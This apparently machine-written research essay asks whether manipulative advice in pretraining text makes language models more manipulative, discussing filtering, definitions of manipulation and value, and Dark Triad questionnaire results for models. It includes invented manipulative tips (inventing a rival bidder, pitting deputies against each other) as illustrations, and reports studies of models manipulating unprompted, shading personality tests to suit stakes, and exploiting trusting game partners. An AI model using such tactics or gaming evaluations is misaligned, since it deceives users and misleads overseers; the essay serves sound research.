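# Whether manipulative advice text in pretraining shapes language models' own manipulative dispositions

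## Manipulative advice in training text and the claim about it

Large language models learn to produce text by predicting billions of words from web pages, books and other writing, including advice on how to get one's way with other people. Much of this advice is harmless. Manipulative advice text is the part that recommends deceiving, pressuring or exploiting people as sound practice, in an ordinary or professional tone. Training on it may make a model more inclined to manipulate the people it deals with, or it may only teach the model how manipulation works.

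Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that developers often train AI systems to imitate human data, which contain manipulative behaviour, and that language models trained on internet text seem to learn how to manipulate people. They also warn that manipulation has no agreed definition. Existing definitions draw on four features: the manipulator's incentive, its intent, the covertness of the influence and the harm done. Covertness helps to separate manipulation from persuasion, because people who know that someone is trying to change their minds can resist.

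Robert Greene's *The 48 Laws of Power*, a self-help book that has sold more than 1.2 million copies in the United States, is a well-known example of the genre. Its laws have titles such as "Conceal Your Intentions" and "Pose as a Friend, Work as a Spy". A 1998 Publishers Weekly review listed among the book's principles that "deceit and manipulation are life's paramount tools". The style is nonetheless refined, with epigrams in the margins and stories about Talleyrand, Bismarck and Catherine the Great.

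### Recommending, depicting and criticising

Most manipulative advice is more ordinary than Greene's and appears as a tip in an advice column or a post. The tips in the left-hand column below are invented. The other columns give a passage that only depicts the same trick and one that criticises it.

| | Recommends | Depicts | Criticises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | If you are selling, mention a second bidder early, whether or not you have one. Buyers who fear losing a house stop haggling over details. | Dana told the couple that another bidder was coming at four. There was no other bidder. By half past three they had offered the full price. | Some guides tell sellers to invent a second bidder. That is a lie, told to frighten people into overpaying. |
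| Dating | After a warm first evening, wait three days to reply, then be charming again. A little uncertainty keeps a new partner attentive. | He waited three days before he answered, as he always did. When he finally wrote, she apologised for having bothered him. | Going silent on purpose, so that someone grows anxious and tries harder, is a cruel way to treat a person who likes you. |
| Management | Tell each of your deputies, in confidence, that the other has doubts about them. They will bring their worries to you, and you will always be well informed. | Within a month both deputies had heard from Ruiz, in confidence, that the other doubted them. They stopped having lunch together. | A manager who sets his deputies against each other ends up with two frightened people who tell him what he wants to hear. |

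A reader could learn the trick from any cell in a row, but the writer's attitude to it changes from left to right. A developer who deleted only the left-hand column would therefore remove the endorsement and keep most of the information.

The usual cleaning tools cannot separate out that text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the ways developers remove harmful text into eight kinds, including word lists and toxicity classifiers. A word list flags sentences that contain a listed obscenity or slur, and none of the nine passages contains one.

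Toxicity classifiers score text, and the best known is Google's Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, but Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) explains that the service was trained on online comments and defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The tip about the second bidder is courteous to its reader, and the house buyer it harms is not part of the discussion.

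Studies of other kinds of calmly worded harm found similar results. In *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022), tweets with implicit misogyny averaged 0.493 on Perspective, well below Google's recommended threshold of 0.7. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) describes a comment that suggested, in the tone of a household tip, shutting people in a room piped to a car exhaust. Human raters found it toxic, but Perspective gave it a low score and gave high scores to mild swearing that raters did not mind. If a toxicity filter caught any of the nine passages, it would more likely be one from the right-hand column, which contains the words *lie* and *cruel*, than one giving the advice.

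Tone is a poor guide to honesty in professional writing too. *BeanCounter*, by Wang and Levy, is a corpus built from American companies' official filings. Its sentences that mention a nationality, religion or similar identity score 59 to 89% lower on toxicity than comparable sentences from the web. But some of the filings came from firms that had committed fraud, and Wang and Levy used the regulator's enforcement records to identify them.

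A classifier can do better if its designers tell it to look at intent. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for GPT-4o to separate pages that discuss a harm from pages that promote it. On 491 pages labelled by experts, this method found 79% of the promoting pages, against 51% for Perspective. Both this method and a smaller model trained on its labels made many of their mistakes on pages that merely report something hateful or violent. Classifiers can therefore distinguish depicting from endorsing, with some errors. But the list of harms in the study covers only hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. It does not include politely worded manipulative advice, such as how to play two deputies against each other.

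### How much of it there is

Nobody appears to have published a count of manipulative advice text in a large corpus, but researchers have counted harmful text in general. Mendu and colleagues labelled a million pages each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned collections drawn from it. Pages promoting one of the five harms made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. Those figures include some crude manipulation. One scraped snippet they label toxic advises the reader to send a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test and copy in his girlfriend.

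Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a different harm classifier over a large sample of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. It rated 4.7% of distinct documents as moderately harmful or worse, but most of those ratings were too severe. A stronger model re-read 975 documents from the worst class, confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The audit covered only documents that the classifier had flagged, so it is unknown how much harmful text the classifier missed, and the misses would include politely worded manipulative advice. These percentages therefore give neither a minimum nor a maximum for how common manipulative advice is.

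Commercial books do reach training sets. *YuLan* (2024), a report on an open model, lists popular Chinese e-books and Books3, a collection of around 197,000 books, among the model's training sources. That does not establish that Greene's book was included. Even a tiny share of a corpus can amount to many books. To illustrate the scale with a made-up share, if one in ten thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in a 500-billion-token corpus belonged to the genre, that would be 50 million tokens, or roughly 300 long books.

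Counting the manipulative advice in training text would also require deciding what qualifies. The Apple Books page for *The 48 Laws of Power* markets it to readers who want to conquer, defend themselves or just understand how power works. Greene has said that only four or five of the laws are overtly manipulative. Each chapter mixes recommendations with historical anecdotes, so counting by passage could give a very different result from counting by book.

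### From predicting text to being an assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and the claim about manipulative advice concerns the first. In pretraining, the model works through a huge body of text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training then adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

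where $x_t$ is the token that really came next. The loss is small when the model gave that token a high probability. Midtraining is the last part of pretraining, on a smaller and better selected mix of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled character of its own. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, by means of example conversations, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards some behaviour over other behaviour. The proportions are lopsided. Minder and colleagues pretrained their larger models on 500 billion tokens and post-trained them on 300,000 short conversations.

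The formula does not measure truth or approval. After "mention a second bidder early, whether or not you have", a good predictor gives a high probability to *one*. After "Some guides tell sellers to invent a second bidder. That is a", it gives a moderate probability to *lie*. The same parameters make both predictions, and both must be good to keep the loss low. In this sense, a base model is not trained to favor Greene's advice over his critics' objections.

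The text could still be harmful. A writer's traits and values show throughout a text, so inferring what sort of person wrote it helps a model predict the next token. Minder and colleagues set out the hypothesis that models therefore learn to simulate many personas, or consistent characters with their own values, and that post-training builds the assistant from parts of them. If so, a base model trained on manipulative advice has learned some manipulative personas, and the assistant might inherit some of their traits.

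### The causal claim

Stated exactly, the claim is that, holding all else fixed, a model pretrained with manipulative advice text manipulates more, unasked, than a model pretrained without it. Let $C$ be the training corpus, $G$ the manipulative advice in it, and $R$ an equal amount of other text to fill the gap. Let $m$ be the rate at which the finished assistant manipulates people when nobody has asked it to. The claim is then

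$$\mathbb{E}[m(C)] > \mathbb{E}[m((C \setminus G) \cup R)],$$

with the average taken over repeated training runs, since two runs on the same text can differ by chance.

The word "unasked" separates a disposition from mere knowledge. A model that writes a high-pressure sales script on request has shown that it knows how. The gap can be large: in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), an automated judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of a model's responses on public policy when the researchers explicitly steered it towards manipulation, and in 8.8% when they did not. (Whether a disposition also amounts to a value, a stable priority behind a model's choices, is a further question.)

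Holding all else fixed is difficult. Two companies' models differ in far more than their training text, and post-training alone can teach manipulation. Carroll and colleagues note that a system optimised for human approval or clicks may learn to manipulate people to get them. Even deleting documents changes the order and amount of the remaining text. Minder and colleagues avoided that problem in their own comparison by leaving unwanted documents in the training batches and switching off learning from them.

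The claim, together with the hope that filtering would help, rests on four premises:

1. Models have manipulative dispositions that researchers can measure.
2. Text about how people treat one another transfers to the assistant's own conduct.
3. The effect survives post-training.
4. Removing the text removes the disposition.

A single score for how manipulative a model is may not mean much. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks, and ranked them by how often they manipulated. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relation, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another. Models do manipulate at measurable rates, but an experiment on training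 text would have to report its effect separately for each setting.

On its face, transfer is the least supported premise. Greene writes for ambitious humans, and the nine passages above never mention an AI. A model could learn that human sellers invent bidders without inferring that assistants do the same. Developers also use post-training partly to suppress conduct like this, so an effect in the base model could disappear from the finished product. The effect could also persist, since Minder and colleagues found that value-laden text added from the start of pretraining still changed their models' choices after identical post-training. However, they added good examples, and removing bad ones may work differently.

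Read literally, the premise about removal is stronger than the causal claim, which is true if the two models differ at all in how manipulative they are. If a filter lowered unprompted manipulation from 9% of responses to 8%, the causal claim would be true, but a developer would still have nearly the same problem. The model would still learn manipulative tactics from novels, transcripts and critical essays, and human feedback could still reward them.

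As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed this genre alone and measured the effect. The "Filtered" model that Minder and colleagues trained for comparison learned nothing from documents above a general harm threshold. Their classifier came from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), and its scoring instructions warn against risky financial, legal and medical advice but have no criterion for manipulation. The filtered model therefore probably learned from most of the polite manipulative advice in its corpus, as the unfiltered one did.

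## Output, knowledge, disposition and value

Testing the causal claim requires comparing how often two models manipulate people, so the tester needs a definition of manipulation that applies to models. The tester also has to decide what kind of change to look for, because filtering the pretraining data could make a model worse at explaining confidence tricks without making it more honest.

### What counts as manipulation

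Of the four marks that Carroll and colleagues use, a tester can apply incentive, harm and covertness without settling whether a model has intentions.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward or lowers its loss in training. Pretraining gives a model an incentive to reproduce manipulative text wherever the corpus contains it. But the incentive is a property of the training setup, and a system may never learn to act on it. A system that produced text at random could also, very rarely, manipulate someone even if it had no incentive to.

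On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an act harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this definition, inventing a rival bidder clearly harms a buyer who pays £10,000 too much as a result. The definition is harder to apply when a chatbot shifts someone's politics, because people disagree about which politics leave a person better off.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. Testers can ask people what they noticed, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.

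Intent is the difficult mark, and Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on how to measure it or on how much of it manipulation requires. Their definition makes no claim about minds. To exclude accidents, it says that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. One possible test is to change the situation and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, if the buyer says that rival bidders don't worry her, the assistant might switch to a false deadline.

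For counting a model's acts, a workable definition of manipulation is steering a person's belief or choice by bypassing their judgement, in a way they do not notice and would object to if they did. Intent then matters only as a pattern across acts. One misleading sentence may be a mistake, but misleading people whenever doing so helps one side is systematic.

This definition does not depend on whether the manipulation succeeds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* distinguishes the harm in the process, which undermines a person's reasoning even if they see through it, from the harm in the outcome, which depends on whether they change their mind in a way that hurts them. In its experiments, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. The claim about training text concerns a model's tendency to manipulate,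 which can be the same whether the model is skilled or clumsy at it.

Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, but persuasion also needs consent. Carroll and colleagues call it coercion when people know that someone is influencing them but do not agree to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* instead treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence openly and leaves the person room to think. The disagreement is mostly about words, since on either account a seller may show a buyer the invoice for the new roof but may not invent another bidder.

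Carroll and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation need not create a false belief. In their example, someone who wants to keep another person off a plane tells them about recent crashes, all of them real. A test that only checks whether a model's statements are true will therefore miss part of what the model learns from manipulative advice.

### Four things a filter might change

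Suppose a developer removes manipulative advice from the corpus, retrains the model and uses it to answer messages for people selling a house. The new model could differ from the old one in four ways.

| | What it is | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | What the model says in one setting | The share of replies to one fixed message that mention a bidder who does not exist |
| Knowledge | What the model can explain or do when asked | Its score when asked to explain the trick, spot it in a transcript or write an example |
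| Disposition | What the model tends to do unasked | The rate of manipulative acts over a stated distribution of situations, none of which requests one |
| Value | The priority that explains its choices across settings | A common factor that predicts choices in new situations, and still does so when wording, incentives and refusal habits change |

Output is the easiest of the four to measure and the least informative, since a small change to the prompt may reverse the result. Testing knowledge requires more than one kind of question. A model that declines to write a seller's lie may not know how to write it or may be unwilling to, and asking it to warn a buyer about the trick helps to show which.

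A disposition is an average. If $q(s)$ is the probability that the model manipulates someone in situation $s$, and $D$ is the distribution of situations, then

$$m_D = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}[q(s)].$$

A model's measured rate of manipulation depends on the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a model manipulates in 2% of customer-service chats and 40% of negotiations (invented figures). A test split evenly between the two gives a rate of 21%, while a test with nine chats for every negotiation gives 5.8%. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticise most existing measures of models' tendencies for this problem. They add that a single rate may not distinguish a tendency from a lack of skill or a habit of refusing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that some tendencies predict behaviour in one domain and are irrelevant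 in another.

A value has to do more than summarise past behaviour. The simplest way to write it down borrows a curve from educational testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$q(s) = \sigma\big(a_s(v - b_s)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $v$ is the model's willingness to manipulate, which is the same in every situation. The threshold $b_s$ is the willingness at which the model would manipulate half the time in situation $s$, and $a_s$ sets how sharply behaviour changes around that point. With $a_s = 1$ and $v = 0$, a model manipulates 50% of the time where the threshold is 0 and 12% of the time where it is 2. If filtering lowered $v$ to −1, the rates would fall to 27% and 5%. If filtering merely removed one trick, the rate would fall only where that trick is useful. So if filtering changed the value, the model should also manipulate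 less in situations nobody has tested yet.

Behaviour can change with incentives and still meet the requirement about incentives, as long as the model's priority predicts the change. A model that puts winning first should manipulate more as the prize grows, and one that puts honesty first should stay honest until it would lose a great deal by doing so. Refusal habits are a separate complication, including in experiments on pretraining, because post-training can teach a model to refuse certain requests whatever its other priorities are.

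Romero-Alvarado and colleagues go on to modify the curve, because too little of a tendency can spoil a task as well as too much. Their example offers a certain $10, an even chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average ($15), and both a very cautious model and a reckless one would miss it. They multiply two curves, so that success is likely only inside a band:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big),$$

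where $\theta$ is the model's tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the edges of the band and $A$ scales the peak to 1. The band suits a test that scores success at a task. For a plain count of manipulative acts, the one-sided curve is enough.

The same disposition can also come from different values. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models 3,000 two-option dilemmas, labelled each option with the values behind it, and ranked each model's values by how often it chose them over others. Choices that expressed care for others were 1.69 times as likely to involve deception as choices that did not. Another model labelled both the values and the deception, so the labelling may account for some of that link. Still, a model could learn to lie to protect a patient without reading Greene, and filtering out his genre might not affect that behaviour.

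### Hard cases

Suppose a model has complete knowledge of confidence tricks but, as far as anyone can tell, no disposition to use them. It would be a better assistant than an ignorant model for someone who has just received a suspicious email. But a developer who judged a data filter by how much of this knowledge it removed would count the model as a failure. Even if testers see no manipulation in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. And if the model had nothing to gain from manipulation in any of those trials, they provide little evidence about its values.

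Another model refuses to write a manipulative message but exploits its partner in a game. It promises to cooperate, waits until the partner has committed, then takes everything. This would not count as manipulation in a game like poker, where players accept bluffing. But if the partner had good reason to trust the promise, the model has a manipulative disposition in games along with a habit of refusing certain requests. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) explains such a mixture by arguing that training on people's preferences reinforces superficial dispositions without teaching a model to reason about conflicting norms. This model would look safe if judged by its refusal rate. Exploitation in one game does not establish a value either. To test for one, the tester would have to use the game result to predict what the model does elsewhere, such as in a salary negotiation.

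A model that manipulates only when told to play a schemer has shown that it knows how to manipulate and follows instructions, not that it is disposed to manipulate without such a request. But it is hard to decide which situations contain no such request. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, even the model that was not told to manipulate had a covert goal of winning the participant over to one side, along with an instruction not to deceive. Its 8.8% rate on public policy therefore reflects its disposition when it has a hidden agenda, and is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary chats. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a model may treat a scenario that opens with "you are the most ruthless agent in the city" as a request to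 scheme. Testers can vary how strong the hint is and report the rate of manipulation at each level.

The most important case for filtering is a model that has lost the vocabulary of manipulation but still withholds facts to win. It cannot define *gaslighting* or name any of Greene's laws. Yet when it acts for a house seller and the buyer asks about the cellar, it praises the new boiler and doesn't mention the damp. Everything it says is true, but if it does this whenever the truth would cost the seller money, it has a manipulative disposition, whatever text or reward that came from. A quiz about manipulation would show a large improvement after filtering, even though the buyer would be no better off.

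### Whether models have values at all

A sceptic can accept all four definitions and still say that nothing meets the last one. On this view, a model produces whatever text fits the context, and talk of its values is a figure of speech. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) compares such talk to saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, which is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally. The paper does not rule out that some system built on a language model could deserve such descriptions. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a model's apparent beliefs invert at once when it is told to act as a villain, which looks to him like prediction from context and not like a psychological state. He allows for a few lasting preferences, such as the support for animal welfare in Anthropic's Claude models.

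The sceptic has good experimental support. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models an opinion survey and changed only its format, for instance by reversing the order of the answer options. The models' answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. They then revisited a finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model favoured some countries when forced to choose, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison once the scale included a neutral option.

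That ranking of countries was not a value by the definition above, because it disappeared when the format changed. Equal concern for everyone may or may not be a value, since a model that habitually avoids controversy would also pick the neutral answer. Khan and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that such evaluations can never work.

Other changes of context also affect the values and tendencies a model expresses. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values models express in short answers and those they express in long ones. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) concludes that standard benchmarks alone cannot estimate how a model will behave once people use it, because the values it expresses depend so much on the conversation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues could raise or lower most of their twelve models' scores for risk aversion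 and other tendencies just by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

Philosophers disagree about what would make such attributions true. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) roughly defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that instability is potentially the most serious threat to applying this view to language models, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, or persona, with its own desires. The second is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the varied behaviour. They leave the question open.

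Which of those replies is right affects what filtering could do. If each conversation has its own agent, removing manipulative advice might make scheming agents rarer. The model's disposition would then change, but no single value would explain the change. If the model has a single goal, to please, that goal probably comes more from post-training than from advice columns, and filtering might barely change it.

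We can use the word "value" without deciding whether a language model has a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as desiring something, whether or not it has a mind. The drawback is that even simple machines have quasi-desires under this definition. Congdon quotes Chalmers's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, whose behaviour we can interpret as a desire to cover the flat.

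*AI Wellbeing* (2025) answers a similar worry about thermometers with a principle it credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified only when it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. For a language model, the rival explanation is a list of separate habits, with one rate of manipulation for each setting. Such a list fits the existing data perfectly but can't predict what the model will do in a new setting. If a single number for the model's willingness to manipulate does predict its behaviour there, the word "value" is justified, and a sceptic can accept the prediction without accepting that the model has a mind.

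Some results suggest that models have stable tendencies to predict. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) found models relatively consistent across paraphrases and translations, about as much as its human participants. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and argue that the models' answers vary with the wording but stay around a fixed centre. Eleven of the 21 models they single out varied less than any national group of people. These were survey answers, however, and a firm habit of giving agreeable answers would produce the same pattern.

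A model's choices in dilemmas are better evidence of its values than its answers to surveys. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rank their values directly, the stated rankings correlated slightly negatively with the rankings inferred from their choices (−0.115 and −0.318). Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked, but their choices ranked it first. The rankings from choices also varied less across contexts than the stated rankings did across wordings.

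The models' choices in the dilemmas also predicted their results on HarmBench, a separate test of whether models assist with crimes and other misuse. Across 28 models, those that gave more weight to truthfulness in the dilemmas tended to do better on HarmBench (correlation 0.43), and those that gave more weight to care tended to do worse (−0.48). This is the right kind of evidence, but HarmBench largely measures whether a model refuses. The result does not meet the requirement about refusal habits, because safety training could have produced both the refusals and the choices.

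Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested prediction more directly. They trained a classifier to forecast which exam-style questions a model would get right, first from the abilities each question demands and then also from the tendencies it draws on, such as caution. Adding the tendencies improved the classifier's score by 0.019 on benchmarks it had not seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It made no significant difference on familiar benchmarks. The gain is small, but it appeared on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a real common factor ought to help. The study covered four tendencies and did not include manipulation.

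The evidence so far leans against the idea that models have a general willingness to manipulate. Zaman and colleagues tested six models in several settings, and the rankings of which models manipulated most barely agreed between settings. If a general willingness drove the behaviour, the models that manipulated most in one setting should have tended to do so in the others. Six models is a small sample, though, and a different priority, such as winning, might still explain the pattern if only some of the settings offered something to win. Researchers could test this by varying the prize within each setting and checking whether the models that respond most to it in one setting also do so in the others.

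## Dark Triad and Machiavellianism questionnaires given to models

The simplest way to look for a general willingness to manipulate is to ask about it. Psychologists ask people using questionnaires on the Dark Triad, a group of three related traits: Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating use of others), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). Researchers have been giving the same questionnaires to language models since GPT-3. These self-report measures record what a model says about itself or agrees with, but they don't give it anyone to manipulate.

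### The questionnaires and their scoring

The psychologists Christie and Geis published MACH-IV, a test of Machiavellianism, in 1970. Many of its 20 statements are advice: flatter important people, tell people what they want to hear, and keep your real reasons to yourself unless revealing them helps. Several resemble chapter titles in Greene's book. Some others now seem dated. For example, agreeing that people with incurable diseases should be able to choose a painless death counts as Machiavellian.

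The Short Dark Triad, or SD3, covers all three traits with 27 statements, nine per trait. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Its creators, Jones and Paulhus, started with 41 candidate statements and dropped 14 that fitted no trait well or fitted more than one, according to *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad*. One Machiavellianism statement, in paraphrase, is "I enjoy getting my way by outwitting people". The answer counts as it stands, so strong agreement adds 5. A few statements run the other way, such as a narcissism item about being an average person, and for those an answer $x$ counts as $6 - x$. The trait score is the mean of the nine results:

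$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} r_i, \qquad r_i = x_i \ \text{ or } \ 6 - x_i.$$

Someone who answers 2 to eight of the nine Machiavellianism statements and 5 to the one about outwitting people scores 21/9, or 2.33. Changing one answer can move the trait score by up to 0.44.

Some of the statements make little sense for a model. A model might disagree that compliments embarrass it, because it does not get embarrassed, and deny being an average person, because it is not a person. These answers are reasonable, but they raise its narcissism score.

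In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) instead built TRAIT, a test for models. With GPT-4's help, they expanded the 71 statements in the SD3 and a questionnaire on the Big Five (broad traits such as agreeableness) into 8,000 short situations, about 1,000 per trait. Typically someone describes their circumstances and asks what to do, and the model picks one of four answers, two that express the trait and two that do not. In an invented example, a user knows about a rival's past mistake and asks how to approach a promotion round. Two answers use the secret and two leave it alone. A high Machiavellianism score on TRAIT means that the model tends to pick manipulative advice. This is closer to the concern about training text than agreement with a slogan is, although the model is still choosing between ready-made answers.

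To score a model, Lee and colleagues present the options in two arrangements, average the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, and take the option with the highest average. The trait score is the percentage of questions on which that option expresses the trait, so random guessing scores about 50%. Two psychologists sorted a sample of 200 answers into high and low with 97.5% accuracy.

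Models also answer TRAIT more consistently than the SD3. Across eight models, reversing the order of the options changed 66.5% of SD3 answers but 28.2% of answers to TRAIT's Dark Triad questions. When asked to answer in their own words, the models refused 45.7% of SD3 items and 3.3% of TRAIT items. A model's SD3 score may therefore reflect about half the questionnaire and depend on the order of the options.

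### From GPT-3 to recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, gave the Short Dark Triad (SD3) questionnaire to four OpenAI models and Llama 2, using every possible order of the answer options. They compared the scores with human averages from ten studies covering 7,863 people. On Machiavellianism, GPT-3 scored 3.13 and GPT-4 scored 3.19, against a human average of 2.96. Four of the five models scored above the human average on all three traits, and GPT-4 scored below it only on psychopathy. Li and colleagues interpreted these results as a relatively dark personality pattern.

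GPT-3's above-average scores may reflect random answering. A respondent who picks answers at random would average 3 on every trait, which is higher than the human averages of 2.96, 2.97 and 2.09. GPT-3's scores were all close to 3, at 3.13, 3.02 and 2.93. Random answering does not explain GPT-4's results, because its psychopathy score of 1.85 is well below 3.

Other early results for the same models conflicted. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reported that GPT-4 scored below the human average on the SD3. In *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), most models scored below the human norm for Machiavellianism, but GPT-3.5 scored just above it on a day when it had adopted a negative persona.

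Newer models tend to score at or below the human averages. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 2.73 on Machiavellianism, 2.65 on narcissism and 2.16 on psychopathy for seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On TRAIT, Lee and colleagues measured Machiavellianism at 11.0 for GPT-4 and 7.3 for Claude 3 Opus, and psychopathy at 0.3 and 0.0.

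Post-training seems to account for much of this. Lee and colleagues compared the base Llama 2 model with a version that other researchers had trained on example conversations. The Machiavellianism score was 47.8 for the base model and 12.4 for the trained version. Further training on preferences between answers changed the score by less than a point. However, 47.8 is close to what guessing gives, so the base model may have had no consistent leaning for post-training to remove. Not every base model guesses, since Llama 3 8B scored between 17 and 23 before any post-training, depending on the prompt. Researchers who compare base models trained on filtered and unfiltered text should therefore first check that the models' answers aren't just guesses.

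The prompt also affects the scores of finished assistants. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 33.9 on Machiavellianism with one of Lee and colleagues' prompt templates and 5.8 with another, though the questions were the same.

### Faking good and faking bad

Job applicants and defendants sometimes shade their answers to a personality test. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, a study dated September 2026, tested whether models do something similar. They gave TRAIT's Dark Triad questions to seven models, among them GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. The baseline prompt promised that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four other prompts described a setting and its stakes:

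| | Job | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Fake good | Selection for a post at a psychological treatment centre | A review of readiness for release |
| Fake bad | Selection of a senior leader for a restructuring that will hurt employees | An assessment that may lead to treatment instead of punishment |

Although none of these prompts told the model how to answer, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism in the fake-good settings, particularly for the clinic job. Most scored higher on both for the restructuring job, while the fake-bad court setting had mixed effects. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because several models already scored near zero.

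Popa and colleagues then made the fake-bad prompts explicit. The new job prompt told the model to project a ruthless strategic profile, and the court prompt told it to simulate severe impairment. With the job prompt, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points. The court prompt had smaller but substantial effects. GPT-4.1 omitted 37.4% to 61.1% of its answers, mainly under the explicit court prompt, but the answers it gave showed some of the largest increases. Its score under that prompt covers only the questions it answered.

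To summarise the direction of change, the study counts the questions that switched from a low-trait to a high-trait answer, $n_{\text{up}}$, and those that switched the other way, $n_{\text{down}}$. Its index simplifies to

$$Q = \frac{n_{\text{up}} - n_{\text{down}}}{n_{\text{up}} + n_{\text{down}} + 1}.$$

If ten questions out of 1,000 switch upwards and none switch downwards, $Q$ is 0.91, although the trait score has risen by only one percentage point. A $Q$ near 1 means that the change was one-sided, even if it was tiny.

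The explicit prompts test knowledge rather than disposition. The unprompted shifts are better evidence of disposition but harder to interpret. Popa and colleagues used one wording per setting and no paraphrases, reasoning that TRAIT is not very sensitive to wording. But Lee and colleagues had found that 28.1% of answers to TRAIT's Dark Triad questions changed across three prompt templates, so some of the smaller shifts may come from the wording rather than the job or court setting.

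A single Dark Triad score therefore measures a model together with a prompt. The promise of privacy in the baseline prompt is also a framing, and there is no reason to think it draws out a truer answer. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differed by under four points on Machiavellianism, while one sentence of instruction can move a model's score by 70 points. Comparing two models can still be informative if both get the same prompts and the gap between them persists across several different ones.

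*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) and *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) both use the SD3 to check that a personality prompt has taken effect. The questionnaire suits this purpose well because its scores change with the persona.

### Training a model on 36 answers

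Unlike a prompt, training changes the model beyond a single conversation. In an early demonstration, Li and colleagues used 4,318 question-and-answer pairs to train Llama 2 to prefer agreeable, emotionally stable answers to a Big Five questionnaire. The model's Machiavellianism score on the SD3 fell from 3.31 to 2.16. They did not test whether it behaved differently anywhere else.

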